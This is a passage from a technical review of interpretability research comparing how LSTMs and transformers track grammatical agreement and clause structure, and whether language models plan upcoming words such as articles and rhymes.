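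Chance in training seems to determine which head does the lookup. In ten separately trained versions of the smaller Pythia-410M, the leading head at the end of training accounted for between 32% and 88% of the effect and was always in the last third of the layers. In six of the ten versions, a different head had led early in training.

### The layers where the number moves

Earlier work on GPT-2 found something similar with a coarser method. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) took five sizes of GPT-2 and set one neuron at a time to the value it would have had if the subject's number were different. They then averaged the effects of the most influential 5% of neurons in each layer.

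These effects grew steadily towards the last layer when the verb came right after the subject. If anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active only when subject and verb are adjacent. They compare these mechanisms with the short-range and long-range units of the LSTM.

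A single mechanism might explain both patterns, if the influential neurons are those at the subject's position. When the verb comes next, the model predicts it from that same position, so a neuron in the last layer can affect the prediction directly. When other words intervene, an attention head has to copy the subject's number to a later position, and changing neurons at the subject in layers after that would not affect the prediction. This fits the observed drop to zero, and the upper-middle peak is roughly where the main head is in Pythia.

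This reading would also explain why XLNet, a transformer trained to predict words in many different orders, showed the second pattern even when subject and verb were adjacent. XLNet predicts each word from a separate vector at that word's own position, so the subject's number always has to move there, however close the subject is. Finlayson and colleagues instead suggest that training on varied orders kept XLNet from developing two mechanisms.

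The same study found no consistent role for individual attention heads in GPT-2. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (April 2026) still described heads as largely unexplored in causal work on how far different constructions share a mechanism.

### Is there anything like a gate?

The LSTM's syntax unit seems to help keep "cars" from overwriting the number of "boy". A transformer's computations at "cars" cannot change its vector at "boy", so both nouns remain available and the model needs a way to choose between them.

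Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found a possible basis for that choice in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. They used features instead of neurons and estimated how much each feature affected the verb at each position. In "The athlete that the managers like", some features at "athlete" detect whether the noun is singular or plural, and others at "that" detect the start of a relative clause. At "like", the last word of the clause, attention brings in the number of "athlete", and other features promote singular or plural verbs.

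The circuit for prepositional phrases, as in "The secretaries near the cars", shares over 85% of its features with this one. Many of the same features mark the start of both phrases and clauses, so the model seems to detect that a modifier has interrupted the sentence, largely regardless of the modifier's type.

These boundary features are the closest thing in the transformer to the LSTM's syntax unit. The syntax unit stays on throughout the interruption, whereas a boundary feature can be active at one word and later heads can read the information stored there. That could be why the head in Pythia-1B also reads from the preposition, where this information would be stored, but nobody has tested the connection.

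The evidence for boundary features is also weaker than the evidence that the model represents grammatical number. The relative-clause circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted by hand reproduces only about a fifth of the model's preference between verb forms. The circuit includes the boundary features because they affect the choice of verb, but this doesn't establish that they direct attention to the right noun.

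Selection sometimes goes wrong. Pythia-1B's remaining errors at the end of training all involved a second noun of the opposite number, called an attractor. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) likewise reports that attractors continue to cause errors in language models. On one agreement benchmark in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), accuracy rose only from 91.9% for the smallest GPT-2 to 95.6% for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters.

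Finlayson and colleagues found that adding an adverb after the subject, as in "The kids gently", made GPT-2's choice of verb form depend even more strongly on the subject, despite the greater distance between subject and verb. They suspect that the adverb signals that a verb is about to come. If so, GPT-2's use of the subject's number depends on how likely a verb is, which loosely resembles how the LSTM uses its output gate.

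The number unit in the Italian LSTM returned to zero once the verb had come. Transformers offer no direct equivalent of this useful evidence, because the vector at "boy" stays singular whether or not a verb is pending. Finding out whether the number still matters after "will" would require checking whether any attention head still reads it.

Between "boy" and "cars", an LSTM's number unit holds a value already connected to verb forms. In a transformer that only looked things up, the words in between wouldn't need to hold any information about the verb, and the model would form its expectation at "cars", when it retrieved the number. Pythia-1B is close to that, except that it stores a copy of the number at the preposition.

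### Clauses that may have ended

A subject's number is one fact at one position, but the state of an unfinished clause involves several words and can turn out to be wrong. In "Even though the band left the party went on", "the party" looks like the object of "left" until "went" shows that it is the subject of the main clause. An LSTM can revise its state at "went", but a transformer cannot go back and change its vector for "party".

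Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 processes this. They first used a probe that estimates from two words' vectors how close the words are in the sentence's structure. Before "went", the probe attached "party" to "left". The vector at "went" was closer to "party" than the vector at "left" was, so the probe then attached "party" to "went". Adding this vector was enough to change the structure the probe read from them all, even though the earlier vectors stayed the same.

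Their main probes imitate a parser, a program that builds a sentence's structure word by word. The parser keeps a stack of unfinished pieces and at each step either links the top two or waits for another word. After "Even though the band left the party", linking "party" to "left" means that the band left the party, while waiting leaves open that "the party" begins a new clause. The best probe estimated the probability of each action from GPT-2's vectors for the words at the top of the stack.

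Replacing "left" with "performed", which can't take "the party" as its object, made the probe favour leaving "the party" unattached until later words. GPT-2 also assigned "went on" a higher probability after "performed" than after "left", so the probe's output matched the model's behaviour.

To test whether GPT-2 uses this information, Eisape and colleagues adjusted its vectors in small steps to raise the probability that the probe gave to one of the two structures, then let the model continue. Endings that fitted the chosen structure became more likely. Editing an early layer of the smallest GPT-2 had the largest effect, making the main-clause ending about eight times as likely. (The paper also gives this as 3 nats, but that would be a factor of 20, while 3 bits would be a factor of eight.) Eisape and colleagues describe the effects as small in absolute terms. Edits based on two other probes,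 one that relied on distances and one with no stack, did not work as expected.

They take this as evidence that GPT-2 learns stack-like representations, but the experiments support a weaker conclusion because the stack is part of the probe, which stores the unfinished pieces and selects the two words to compare. GPT-2 supplies a vector for each word, and the relation between the two words can be worked out from their vectors. This would fit a model that leaves information where it arose and combines it later, without keeping a running record of what is still open.

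Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied the same kind of ambiguity by examining features in the model. If a comma follows "After the politician signed the bill", the politician signed the bill. If "was" follows, "the bill" is the subject of a new clause. Pythia-70M gave the comma a higher probability than "was", but it favored "was" after "The guitarist knew the song".

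Many of the features that influenced these choices detected particular words. Features in later layers were more grammatical. One was active wherever a subordinate clause could be about to end, and others responded to subjects or to objects. For the politician sentences, the researchers switched on the clause-end features at "signed". At "bill", they switched on the subject features and switched off the object and clause-end features. This reversed the model's preference, while doing the same to random features had no effect.

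They made these changes together, so we can't tell from the reversal whether the model at "bill" looks back to "signed" for a mark that the clause had ended, or relies only on what it has already gathered at "bill". The set of features is also incomplete. The two kinds of sentence scored 3.48 and 0.20, where 1 would mean that the features fully account for the model's preference.

Features for both readings were active at once, with more than half of each group active on average. A probe like the one Eisape and colleagues designed also gave both structures a substantial probability. So Pythia-70M represents both readings in parallel, rather than following one and starting again if it is wrong. Hanna and Mueller leave open whether any part of the model represents the conflict between the two readings.

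They also asked what happens to the first reading afterwards. They gave the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 complete sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled" and asked whether the boy fed the chicken. The correct answer is no, because someone else fed the chicken to the boy. The model answered 83% of these questions correctly for one type of sentence and 71% for the other. But the features behind its answers hardly overlapped with those that had predicted the next word, and changing the earlier grammatical features made little difference. The old reading was still available at the earlier positions, but the model barely used it. Transformers store information automatically, so finding it at some position is even weaker evidence that the model uses it than it would be in an LSTM.

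Both studies concern whether a clause has ended. The stricter of Futrell and colleagues' two tests was whether "even though" or "after" makes a full stop unlikely until a main clause has appeared, and neither study traces how a model does this. An attention head could look back to "after" at each point where the sentence might end, or the model could copy the requirement for a main clause forward. These experiments are consistent with either explanation.

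### How much is due to architecture?

In the first careful comparison of LSTMs and transformers trained on the same text, the LSTM was better at agreement, the opposite of what we would expect if lookup made long dependencies easy. Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018), in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, trained both kinds of model on the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues and tuned each one. The LSTM chose the right verb form more often, and its lead grew with the distance between subject and verb and with the number of attractors. The two models predicted text about equally well, with perplexities of 67 for the LSTM and 69 for the transformer.

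Tran and colleagues suggest that having to compress the past into one vector forces an LSTM to learn the structure of its input. A transformer keeps a representation of each earlier word without having to learn to, but it must still learn which ones to attend to. In their transformers trained directly on verb number, some heads in the upper layers often gave the subject more attention than any other word, but less reliably the further away it was.

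Those transformers had at most four layers. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch alongside an LSTM, a recurrent neural network grammar and an "ordered-neurons" LSTM, whose design favours nested structure. They trained each model on news corpora of 1, 5, 14 and 42 million words. They then ran 34 sets of tests covering agreement, garden paths, unfinished clauses, fillers and gaps, and other constructions.

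Architecture affected the scores more than the amount of text did, and the ordinary LSTM scored worst among the neural models. The table gives each model's size and perplexity, where lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Parameters, smallest to largest text | Perplexity, 1 million words | Perplexity, 42 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 13 to 88 million | 98 | 57 |
| Ordered-neurons LSTM | 31 to 89 million | 72 | 56 |
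| Neural network grammar | 23 to 135 million | 122 | 70 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 530 | 32 |

The neural network grammar predicted text worse than the LSTM at both sizes, but models trained with explicit structure did better on the grammar tests. One of them matched a model trained without explicit structure on about 100 times as much text. Since the neural network grammar is built from recurrent networks, recurrence alone can't explain the LSTM's weaker results on these tests.

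The comparison between GPT-2 and the LSTM doesn't isolate the effect of being able to look back. The two models were trained on the same text but differed in size. The LSTM had two layers of 256 units, and Hu and colleagues did little tuning beyond the settings recommended for each design. Kuncoro and colleagues had shown that size and tuning both matter a lot for an LSTM, so the result shows only that a large transformer can beat a small LSTM. The earlier comparison of the two designs, in which a well-tuned LSTM beat a small transformer, doesn't isolate the effect either.

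### Two subjects still in store

Nested sentences are a better test of whether a model stores pending grammar or looks it up, because the two methods should fail on them for different reasons. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* concludes that the LSTM's agreement mechanism can handle only one level of nesting. A transformer keeps both subjects at their own positions, so it shouldn't have the same capacity limit.

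GPT-2's results supported this when the inner subject and verb were adjacent, as in "The keys that the man holds are". *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* tested four sizes of GPT-2 and the English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues. All four transformers made almost no errors on the inner verb, and the largest was also nearly perfect on the outer verb. The LSTM got the outer verb wrong more than 20% of the time.

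Then the researchers added three words to the inner clause, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are". Every GPT-2 model and the LSTM now did worse than chance on the inner verb, "holds", when its subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. The LSTM also did worse than chance when the subject was plural and the other two nouns were singular. All the models still did better than chance on the outer verb, "are", although it is further from its subject.

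GPT-2's failure closely resembles the LSTM's, but lack of storage can't be the cause, because the number of "man" is still available when the model has to predict "holds". Its heads probably read from the wrong noun, or from several, and two plural nouns outweigh one singular. Finlayson and colleagues found a general leaning towards plural verbs in GPT-2 too, which would explain why the reverse case was easier. No one has traced the heads in these sentences to check.

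A later result also suggests that the number is available. According to a review, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), transformers handle complex nested sentences as well as people do if the prompt starts with a few examples. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so the model must already have been able to find the right noun. The review adds that people, too, may need practice before they do well on the hardest sentences.

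These results don't come from a matched comparison of architectures, because GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text and the LSTM on about 90 million words.

### Recurrent models after the LSTM

Newer recurrent designs would allow a fairer comparison. Like earlier recurrent networks, RWKV, Mamba and xLSTM, all introduced since 2023, summarise the past in a fixed-size state, but researchers can train them on as much text as they use for transformers. Mamba uses each incoming word to compute how much to update its state, so this computation is an obvious place for a keep-or-update signal.

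A limited search found no agreement tests of these models from 2025 or 2026, though some may exist. LaTIM, a 2025 method by Hugo Pitorro and Marcos Treviso cited in *Rethinking Mamba-3 Integration Rules* (2026), is designed to measure how the tokens in a text interact inside Mamba models. Such a method could indicate whether "boy" still influences the prediction of the verb after "The boy near the cars", and patching parts of the state could then show whether that influence concerns number.

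The nested sentences would be the most informative to test. A Mamba model and a transformer of the same size, trained on the same text, might both fail on "holds" in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". If copying the singular number of "man" back into Mamba's state fixed the error, the state would have lost the number before the verb. The transformer still stores the number at "man", so redirecting an attention head to that word should fix its error.

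## Do transformers choose a later word before writing the words that lead to it?

In "The boy near the cars greets the guy", the form of "greets" depends on "boy", which the model has already read. An LSTM stores the noun's grammatical number, while a transformer mostly looks it up. In other cases, the form of an English word depends on a word that comes later. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if the next word will be "accountant" and "a" if it will be "bookkeeper". After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", it should write "is", because the next number will be 1.

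Hanna and Ameisen used sentences like these to test the two conditions in their definition of planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word or idea causes the model to write it. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words that lead up to it.

A model can represent a later word in advance (forward planning) without using it to select the words that lead to it (backward planning). After reading "The capital of Texas", for example, a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the word in between, "is", would be the same whatever the capital was called.

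### An article that depends on an unwritten noun

Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, 458 descriptions of jobs and objects. The right article was "an" in 105 cases and "a" in the rest. All five models got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, but the two smallest did so by always writing "a". Accuracy on "an" rose with size, and only the largest model exceeded 80%.

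On the sentences about animals, every model did well when the correct verb was "are". When it was "is", the two smallest models failed and the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance. Models with 8 billion or more parameters made no errors. The small models could do the subtraction, since they still wrote the right number when the researchers supplied the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". But they did not use that number in time to choose the right verb.

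To see how the larger models succeed, Hanna and Ameisen traced which features influenced the choice of article. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at "is", before the article. They fed into features that promote the word "accountant", and these activated features that promote "an". The "accountant" features seem to represent the word wherever it is relevant, and aren't reserved for planning.

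When the researchers set the planning features to zero, the correct article became less likely where it was "an", but its probability barely changed where it was "a". This difference makes sense if "a" is the default and a model needs information about the noun mainly to override it. Where a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying the planning features by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Boosting the planning features also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. These models had far fewer planning features active when they failed than when they succeeded, so they seem to have the same mechanism but use it unreliably.

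Planning features like "accountant" affect the output mostly through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" feature happens to point partly in the direction of "an" in the model's output and so raises the score of "an" directly. They froze all the other features and changed only the planning features, so that any effect came from the planning features' direct influence on the output. Zeroing them now did less harm, and boosting them hurt about as often as it helped. Another objection is that a model may treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that is much less plausible for "is 1".

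The researchers measured how these interventions affected the article, not the noun, so the results are mainly evidence about backward planning. The evidence for forward planning comes from a separate experiment, in which they boosted the planning features while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the corresponding noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it.

It is also unclear whether the model has chosen a noun when it writes the article. At "is", it may often have something closer to a weighted list of candidates than a decision. Suppose it gives "accountant" a probability of 0.45, "auditor" 0.15 and "bookkeeper" 0.40. The correct probability for "an" is then 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, which the model can work out without choosing any of the three. If the software then draws "a", "bookkeeper" follows, and the article has determined the noun. Hanna and Ameisen found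 signs of this when they supplied the article themselves. The larger models wrote the intended noun more than 80% of the time after the right article, but even the best models did so only 30 to 40% of the time after the wrong one.

Results in other languages were mixed. In Spanish, where the article has to match the noun's gender, no model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right. The few planning features that were active often responded to the English word, which has no gender. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the noun determines which measure word is used. Swapping the planning features between ten Chinese sentences produced the expected measure word 20% of the time in the weakest model and 52% in the best.

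### How small models get the article right

Kim and Lee's *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (September 2026) suggests that even small models use the upcoming noun in ordinary text. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, they first looked for a direction in the word vectors that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from those beginning with a consonant sound. They fitted the direction on regular words such as "apple" and "banana" and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". The direction classified at least 95% of the exceptions correctly in each model, so it tracks sound rather than spelling.

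Next they fitted a linear map from a model's state just before the article to its state one token later, when it predicts the noun. In late layers, the map's five candidates included the correct noun about 90% of the time, far more often than at randomly chosen positions. Finally, they ran the map backwards to find the direction in the earlier state that encodes the sound of the expected noun. Changing the state along that direction flipped the article in 84 to 90% of cases. The figure was 86% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and similar interventions in French and Italian models worked in 75% and 66% of cases.

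This differs from the Qwen3 result, in which the smallest models always wrote "a", partly because Kim and Lee kept only Wikipedia passages in which the model's top predictions were the right article and noun. Their study therefore shows how small models succeed, but not how often.

The intervention also has a weakness, because in English the sound of the noun and the choice of article go together almost perfectly. A direction fitted to predict the sound could therefore encode only that the next word is "an", and changing it would flip the article without involving any noun. The flips occurred only in the last layers, after the forecast of the noun had appeared, which fits this explanation as well as Kim and Lee's. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism through a probe and did not trace the computation. They also did not check whether changing the direction changed the noun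 that followed, so the experiment did not test forward planning.

### Choosing a rhyme before the line begins

An article comes only one word before its noun. Rhyming verse allows a test over a longer distance, because the rhyme scheme constrains the end of a line long before the model reaches it. A model could write the line freely and find a rhyme at the end, or choose a rhyming word first and write a line that leads to it.

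Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to choose a rhyme only at the end of a line, but found that it picked out possible rhymes before starting the line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the newline between the two. Features for the sound of "it" had activated them, and they in turn promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

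The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line, where at "like" they promoted features that are active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains no comparison. Intervening in the same way at any other token did not change the last word. This case inspired Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions and is the clearest example of one representation meeting both.

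To test whether the mechanism was general, Lindsey and colleagues injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the newline in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time, although the word usually didn't rhyme. After a first line about moonlight, for example, injecting "rabbit" produced "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Because the injected word overrode the rhyme, these features must represent a particular word and not just a sound.

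The 70% measures forward planning only. The evidence that the rest of the line adapts comes from examples that vary. A first line about boxes of books led to stories that make "pages hop and bounce like a rabbit", which prepares the reader for "rabbit". A line about a bot named Claude led to "who tried to be helpful and green", which doesn't prepare the reader for "green". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their dictionary of features may lack some of the words.

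### Do open models plan their rhymes?

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same mechanism in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word that would end the second line. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the newline did clearly better than one at the next token, so the newline held an unusual amount of information about the rhyme. In ordinary prose, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did.

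They then tested whether the models used this information. In one pair of prompts, the first had a line ending in "fright" and the second had the same line ending in "fear". They ran the first prompt with the activations at one position replaced by those from the second, and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results of replacing the activations at that position in every layer, for some of the larger models, averaged over five such pairs.

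| Model | Replacing the last word of the first line | Replacing the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model used the rhyme information at the newline. In this model, five attention heads around layers 28 to 30 copy the rhyme from the last word to the newline. Replacing only what these heads copy changed the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole state at the best single layer. In every other model, the rhyme could be decoded at the newline but had almost no effect.

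The high figures for the last word are not evidence of planning. Replacing every layer at "fright" with those from "fear" is nearly the same as changing the word in the prompt, so any model that rhymes should change its rhyme in response. It could do this by looking back at the end of the line, just as a transformer looks back at "boy" when it produces a verb. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so even the Gemma result doesn't show that the model chose the preceding words to fit it.

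Hanna and Ameisen found this kind of look-back mechanism in Qwen3. The model shows little sign of planning when it begins the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line end become active and direct attention to the end of the first line, and attention heads copy the rhyme's sound from there. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with features for another sound, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This was fairly effective, since their normal success rate was no more than about 60%.

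The words in the middle of the line changed too, more than random sampling would explain. To test whether these changes helped prepare for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one and had the model finish each while they still pushed it towards that rhyme. It found the rhyme equally often in both, so the altered words did not seem to help. At short range, though, some features for a specific word, such as "night", were active a little before it and seemed to prepare for it with "in the". But when the researchers boosted features of this kind in stories, at most about 10% of the continuations were coherent, contained the word and had adapted to it.

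### A more favourable test

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers used steering, adding a vector to a model's activations as it runs. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged the activations at the end of many lines with each rhyme, took the difference between the two averages, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at the end of one new line. Before steering, a Gemma model followed "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

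To test whether the middle of the line leads to the rhyme, they removed the last word of the second line and had the same model fill it in. The model had no first line and no steering, so only the remaining words of the second line could point to the rhyme. All the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at similar rates.

The tests probably explain the difference from the Qwen3 couplet result, since Maar and colleagues also studied Qwen3 models. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to push the model towards the new rhyme while it completed the second. That could have been enough to produce the rhyme after almost any words, which would hide any help the words gave. Removing the first line and the continued push makes the test more sensitive to that help.

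But it also allows another explanation, which is that a line about a bird may lead to "sing" because of its subject, without any planning for the rhyme. Steering partly addresses this, because the first line stays the same while the rhyme changes. Even so, lines that end in "night" and "light" share subjects as well as a sound, and an average over them may reflect some of both.

Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, as Ma and Rui had found, and also in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which Ma and Rui had not tested. A model therefore doesn't need to be especially large to have a planning site at the newline. The 27-billion model doesn't depend completely on that site. It still rhymed well when the researchers blocked attention to either the newline or the last word, and failed only when they blocked both. In the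 9-billion model, two attention heads read from both positions throughout the second line, but they contributed much to the next word only at certain points, usually near the end.

Questions gave similar results. The researchers paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and steered at the question mark from one answer towards the other. All 23 models, even those with 1 billion parameters, changed both the noun and the article before it. However, the steering vector could have contained a preference for "a" or "an" as well as the noun. Pairs that share an article, such as "elephant" and "owl", would have shown whether the noun can change while the article stays the same.

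### Why decoding a later word isn't enough

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) define planning more loosely. They count a model as planning a paragraph if information about that paragraph can be decoded from the model's activations before it writes the paragraph. They took the activations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at the blank line between two paragraphs and tried to reconstruct the next paragraph in two ways. First, they inserted the activations into a copy of the model with an otherwise empty prompt and let it write. Second, they used a linear map to convert the activations into a vector that a separate program could turn back into text.

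They scored the reconstructions by how similar in meaning they were to the real paragraph. Text written from an empty prompt scored 0.20, text from the inserted activations 0.43, and text from the linear map 0.55. Given the first five tokens of the paragraph, the model scored 0.50, and given the whole preceding text, it scored 0.82. The blank line holds about as much information about the next paragraph as its first five tokens do.

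None of this meets the two conditions. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge that a decoder might infer a plan that isn't there, for instance from information in the activations about the user's request and the text so far. Inserting the activations into an empty prompt shows that they can influence text, but the original model also had access to the whole conversation and may not have needed them.

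Their own timing data are evidence against long-range planning. Using 20 pairs of topics, they looked for the second paragraph's topic in Gemma 2 at tokens around the paragraph break. The similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. If the model has little information about the next paragraph until it is about to begin it, that information can hardly have influenced the previous paragraph.

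Hanna and Ameisen directly tested whether models use the information that probes can decode. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the last token of the prompt. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, that different animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and the original animal usually stayed. Other tokens in the prompt may have supplied the same information, so this doesn't prove that the models had no plan. But there was no sign of a plan in the sentences either, since the words before "fox" in "a small, curious fox" could just as well precede "rabbit".

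### Size, training and newer models

Planning increased with model size in several of these studies, but size alone doesn't explain where it happens, since the newline made little difference in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Training also seems to matter. In the study by Maar and colleagues, models trained to follow instructions generally scored higher on the planning measures than versions without that training.

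Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why ordinary training might encourage planning only weakly. If a model fails to predict "an" during training, the text supplies "an" anyway, and "accountant" is then easy to predict. A model trained by reinforcement learning on text it has written itself has to continue from its own "a", which should encourage planning more strongly, though they did not test this.

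All the models in these experiments are older or much smaller than the strongest models of late 2026. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and the open models have at most 70 billion parameters. The rarity of long-range planning in Qwen3 is therefore weak evidence that it is rare in the strongest models.

### Could an LSTM meet both conditions?

The number units that Lakretz and colleagues found come closest to meeting the first condition, if "a singular verb" counts as an idea that the model represents. They don't meet the second condition. In "The boy that likes the cars greets the guy", a singular unit might well favour "likes" before "greets", but "likes" is singular because it agrees with "boy", not because it prepares for "greets".

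The sentiment unit in Radford and colleagues' network is a more interesting candidate, since it changed whole reviews. But the researchers held the unit at one value throughout, so each word could have responded to it separately. Their experiment can't show that an early value produces a particular later word, or that the words in between lead up to it.

The LSTM studies of agreement, clauses and line length did not test the two conditions, though other studies may have. Training gives LSTMs and transformers the same incentive to anticipate the noun in "an accountant". Information about the likely nouns immediately improves the prediction of the article, so this anticipation does not require pre-caching.

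A test could use the English LSTM in which Lakretz and colleagues found units that track grammatical number. After "Someone who handles financial records is", researchers would change only the part of the model's state that distinguishes one expected noun from another. Changing the expected noun from "accountant" to "architect" should leave "an" unchanged but change the noun that follows, which would show forward planning. Changing it to "therapist" should also change "an" to "a", which would show that the expected noun affects the word before it.

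Rhyme would be a harder test to interpret in an LSTM. A transformer can look back at the first line for the sound of "grab it" when the second line is about to end. An LSTM would have to carry the sound through every word of the second line to rhyme, so finding it in the state halfway through would show only memory. To show planning, an experiment would have to change the stored rhyme and find that the LSTM then wrote a line that led naturally to the new one.
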